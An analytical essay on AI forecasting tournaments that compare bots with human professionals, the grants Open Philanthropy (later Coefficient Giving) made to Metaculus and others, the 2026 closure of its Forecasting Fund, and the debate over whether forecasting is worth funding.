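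Some forecasts were accurate or erred in the opposite direction. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly, described faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate predictions.

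*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) suggests one reason why good forecasters might misjudge AI. They may have adapted to a period of slow technological change, in which predicting "no change" usually works. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says almost 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%, until the disaster happens. There is an even chance that it won't happen in the first 34 years. The tournament can reward the same habit, because its questions resolve quickly and mostly in favour of the status quo.

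Evidence is mixed on whether policymakers should rely on AI experts instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and found them equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so experts could still be more accurate on AI.

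### Who uses the forecasts

Turan's examples of forecasts that changed decisions were forecasts made by people. A Metaculus user in Ukraine wrote about moving from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, shortly before the Russian invasion, because of the site's forecasts. Turan also said that Metaculus forecasts informed hospitals' planning during the COVID pandemic. Alexander writes that Google DeepMind has consulted human superforecasters about the risks of one of its models. In October 2025 Metaculus launched a policy forecasting challenge with RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, but that doesn't show that RAND relies on AI forecasts.

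Some institutions have begun to publish or test AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published predictions and reasoning from the companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). Alam, Boyle and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco asked ChatGPT for live forecasts of US inflation and found them "largely inaccurate and stale" (*ChatMacro*, 2026). When they had ChatGPT imitate forecasts from past dates, its results were comparable to those of standard methods, so a central bank that had tested it only on past dates would have trusted it too much. Neither publication documents a government, RAND or an AI safety body changing a decision because of an AI forecast.

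Alexander doubts that politicians will pay much attention to AI forecasts, because people already ignore the advice of AI systems that could correct their mistakes, and governments pursue policies that hardly any expert supports. But he thinks people may accept an exact percentage more readily from a machine than from a person, and may be less likely to suspect the machine of bias. A well-known AI forecaster could also build a public reputation, as the election forecaster Nate Silver did. Alexander expects effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, to be easier to convince than politicians.

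Alexander's own experience suggests that even they may resist. In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had just put a great deal of money and effort into securing such a treaty, set the answers aside, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. Alexander admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust AI forecasts.

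The reasons were still good. The tournament's questions mostly concern familiar events over a few months, so its results are weak evidence of how accurately AI can forecast a new kind of treaty between rivals. The two answers may also share the same errors, since AI forecasters usually run on similar models and search the same news. The record of underestimating AI progress doesn't show whether 1% is too low, because faster progress could frighten the two governments into an agreement or leave them too little time to negotiate one.

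But people who apply such doubts only to forecasts they dislike will learn nothing from the forecasts. If the systems had answered 40%, Alexander would have had to ignore the good news for the same reasons. A funder or ministry could guard against this bias by deciding which kinds of questions to trust AI on before seeing the answers.

The treaty forecast alone would not have been enough to decide whether to fund the campaign. Funding a campaign for a treaty with a 1% chance could be worth a lot of money if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe and the campaign could raise the chance to 2%, while even a 20% chance would not justify funding a campaign that made no difference. The donors needed a forecast of what their money would change, and Alexander does not report asking either system for one.

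## Is forecasting worth an AI safety funder's money?

The tournament began with a grant from Open Philanthropy's AI safety budget to measure what AI can do. Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus much larger sums to produce better forecasts and get people to use them, and the dispute over forecasting grants is mostly about this second purpose.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for a series of tournaments comparing how well language models and people forecast. It gave $11.25 million in grants for the general platform, about 21 times as much.

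| Date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Contract for forecasts about machine learning | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services | Global catastrophic risks |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform | Global catastrophic risks |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform | Forecasting |
| 2023–24 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people | Risks from advanced AI |

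Open Philanthropy hoped the 2022 grant would give it, its grantees and others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) similarly argues that more accurate forecasts about AI and biosecurity would help people in those fields make better decisions.

Open Philanthropy made the tournament grant under its call for benchmarks of AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser. In the call, it wrote that some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected only a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the two camps had predicted similar benchmark scores while disagreeing about the danger.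 Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would impress a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who was worried.

Open Philanthropy looked for tasks that resemble real work, a score that rises gradually as agents improve, and at least some tasks that would clearly matter if an AI could do them. The Metaculus tournament does well on the first two, because bots answer the same questions as paid professionals and the head-to-head score can show partial progress. It does less well on the third, since one of Open Philanthropy's examples was an AI making a million dollars on its own, which would matter far more than predicting Tesla deliveries as well as ten Pros. The near-tie of 2026 hasn't resolved the disagreement, as it gives sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change their minds.

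Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million, of which Metaculus received about 2%. Metaculus' *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* put the prizes for the first four contests at $120,000, equal to less than a quarter of its grant.

AI companies have supported the contests since that month, when OpenAI and Anthropic donated model credits to entrants. For the summer 2026 season, Metaculus (2026) covered entrants' model and search costs through donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a partnership with AskNews, a news search service. It did not name a funder for the $50,000 in prizes. The AI companies are therefore subsidising a test of their own models. Metaculus still runs the scoring, but free credits can influence which models entrants choose, so a company's success may partly reflect how many credits it gave away. OpenAI's credits had run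 out faster than the others, and Metaculus expected to ask entrants to use fewer of them.

### The plan to spend $8–10 million

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend much more on AI forecasting. It expected to grant $8–10 million, typically in amounts of $100,000 to $1 million, through a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that closed on 6 February 2026. It would judge projects by their chance of success and by how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. Evidence that decision-makers wanted a project would help an application but was not required.

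The plan assumed that AI would soon match or outperform top superforecasters. Models' accuracy had been rising with the computing power used to train them, and Coefficient Giving thought that ordinary frontier models might reach superforecaster level before 2030, even without special training for forecasting. Specialised systems reached that level, or came very close, within months of the deadline. Ordinary models were still well behind the Pros on Metaculus' leaderboard in May 2026, but Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year. If he is right, ordinary models will reach that level sooner than Coefficient Giving expected.

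Coefficient Giving required applicants proposing new accuracy benchmarks to make a strong case that theirs would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournament and Bench to the Future. It was more interested in tests of whether AI forecasting tools are relevant to decisions. This reflected well on the tournament, but it also meant that another grant for measuring accuracy would have been hard to justify.

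Paying people to build better AI forecasters could also speed up AI in general, which many AI safety funders want to avoid. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that projects might do this by generating useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, because the sums were modest and the money would go to particular uses of AI rather than fundamental improvements in models. The tools could also make models more transparent and better calibrated. Coefficient Giving said it had designed the call to avoid rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities.

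This answer is plausible but incomplete. One project type in the call was software that writes and resolves large numbers of forecasting questions, partly to train AI forecasters, and those questions are the kind of training data the worry is about. Also, a programme too small to speed up AI might be too small to make it much better calibrated. Coefficient Giving needs its money to do more for calibration than for general ability. That could be true if AI companies neglect calibration, because a small grant would then greatly expand the work on calibration while adding almost nothing to the huge effort on general ability.

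The earlier call for agent benchmarks carried a larger risk, which Open Philanthropy also acknowledged and judged worth taking. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of its grants went to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering, a skill that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve. A forecasting tournament looks safer because much of what its entrants build is code for searching the news and combining forecasts, which is of limited use for making a more powerful model.

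### The Forecasting Fund closes

On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had first announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice.

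The fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on the EA Forum. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for that year at over $1 billion, so forecasting received at most about 1.6% of it.

Forecasting projects can still find money, but they now have to compete with other work on AI risk. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund, for example, will support forecasting alongside its main priorities, technical AI safety and AI governance. A proposal for another season of bots against Pros would have to look better than, say, a proposal to test a model for dangerous abilities.

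### The case against funding forecasting

Soon after the closure, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting altogether. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on another, Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

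Abramovitch estimates that effective altruist donors and investors have put close to $100 million into forecasting. Donations to other causes are credited, for example, with getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saving about 200,000 lives with malaria nets. But Abramovitch knows of hardly any case in which a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision. Funders may reasonably make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes, but they have to stop if those successes don't come.

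The post also explains why funders might have kept paying for forecasting. Forecasting is fun, and it lets people feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they are moving a prediction market from 57% to 53%. According to the post, funders started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. They mostly paid for platforms and software, whereas people who needed forecasts would have paid forecasters to answer their questions.

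The $100 million is a rough total. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had not received the millions that Abramovitch attributed to it, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the post. Even if the total is right, the tournament grant was about 0.5% of it. The criticism applies more directly to the platform grants, which Open Philanthropy justified by saying they would lead to better decisions. One Swift Centre forecaster, who likes Metaculus, wrote that Metaculus had received a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much".

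Several people who work in forecasting accepted part of the argument. Another member of the Swift Centre thought that funders had wrongly given most of the money to platforms and research and had neglected helping particular institutions use forecasts. The same member thought a few hundred thousand dollars to maintain Metaculus as a public good would be reasonable. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from clients who want help using forecasts, which is some evidence that customers will pay for them. It says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team.

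A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, doubted that more money for precise accuracy was worthwhile, because no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%. A two-point difference can matter much more when a risk is small, as in the example of the AI testing rule, where 5% and 7% led to opposite decisions. But that precision is worth paying for only if an office can act on the difference. Founders Pledge had recently helped start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, where the main benefit was expected to come from the process of asking precise questions, bringing disagreements into the open and making people's judgements comparable. If the value does come mainly from that process, a cheap and accurate bot could fail to provide most of it.

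### The confidential evidence

The longest defence came from Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Rosenberg says the institute has informed leading AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. Rosenberg compares the institute to think tanks and to data projects such as Our World in Data, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. Rosenberg argues that since governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, a small fraction of that is worth spending on finding out whose predictions to trust.

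One of Rosenberg's examples is public. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament helped persuade Open Philanthropy to launch a call for better AI benchmarks. The Metaculus tournament was probably funded through this call, since the call's text cites the 2022 results. So a forecasting project did change a funding decision, but the accuracy of its forecasts had little to do with it. The project influenced the decision mainly by showing that people who disagreed about AI risk agreed about benchmark scores.

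Forecasting may not improve a decision even when it is documented to have influenced it. A commenter objected that AI companies' safety policies are weak or ignored, and that the institute's advice could have made them worse, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought human extinction from AI very unlikely. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts tend to agree. That makes the advice less dependent on superforecasters' views about extinction, but outsiders still can't check whether it improved the policies.

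Rosenberg also concedes that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, that the research has had far less effect than Rosenberg hoped, and that it may never have enough effect to justify the cost. Rosenberg is optimistic largely because AI could soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and let officials add confidential documents to their questions. But if officials were ignoring forecasts for reasons other than price, making them cheaper doesn't answer Abramovitch's objection.

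### What would settle the dispute?

A commenter in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* asked what measure or threshold would count as enough impact. The institute has targets for prominent citations of its work. Citations show that people have noticed a forecast, but an official can cite one to support a decision they have already made.

The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science experiments, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. The trial could provide much better evidence, but only of fairly large effects. In the earlier example, the AI testing rule was worth $50 million more than it cost, so a programme as expensive as the tournament grant would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting one such decision right by just over one percentage point. If officials otherwise chose correctly half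 the time, a trial would need about 78,000 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement, and about 800 to have the same chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

Forecasting could therefore be worth the money without anyone being able to prove it. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any programme if its supporters could assume a small effect on a big decision. Abramovitch rejects arguments of this kind because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt suggests instead finding out which parts of an organisation's budget depend on forecasts and how much the forecasts changed them. Officials could record their preferred option before and after seeing a forecast, and an outsider with access to the confidential cases could check whether the changes were improvements. A few well-documented changes to large decisions would be a better response to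 Abramovitch than a long list of citations.

The tournament needs a different test, because Open Philanthropy paid for it as a measurement of AI. The test is whether a company, regulator or funder has changed its plans after learning how well AI can forecast. Rosenberg says that ForecastBench's trend towards parity attracted interest from senior US national security officials, which comes close but is not yet a decision. A funder that would act the same way whether the bots were two points ahead or behind has little reason to pay for years of tournaments to find out. It might learn more from testing the bots on conditional questions about AI policy, where nobody yet knows how far behind they are.
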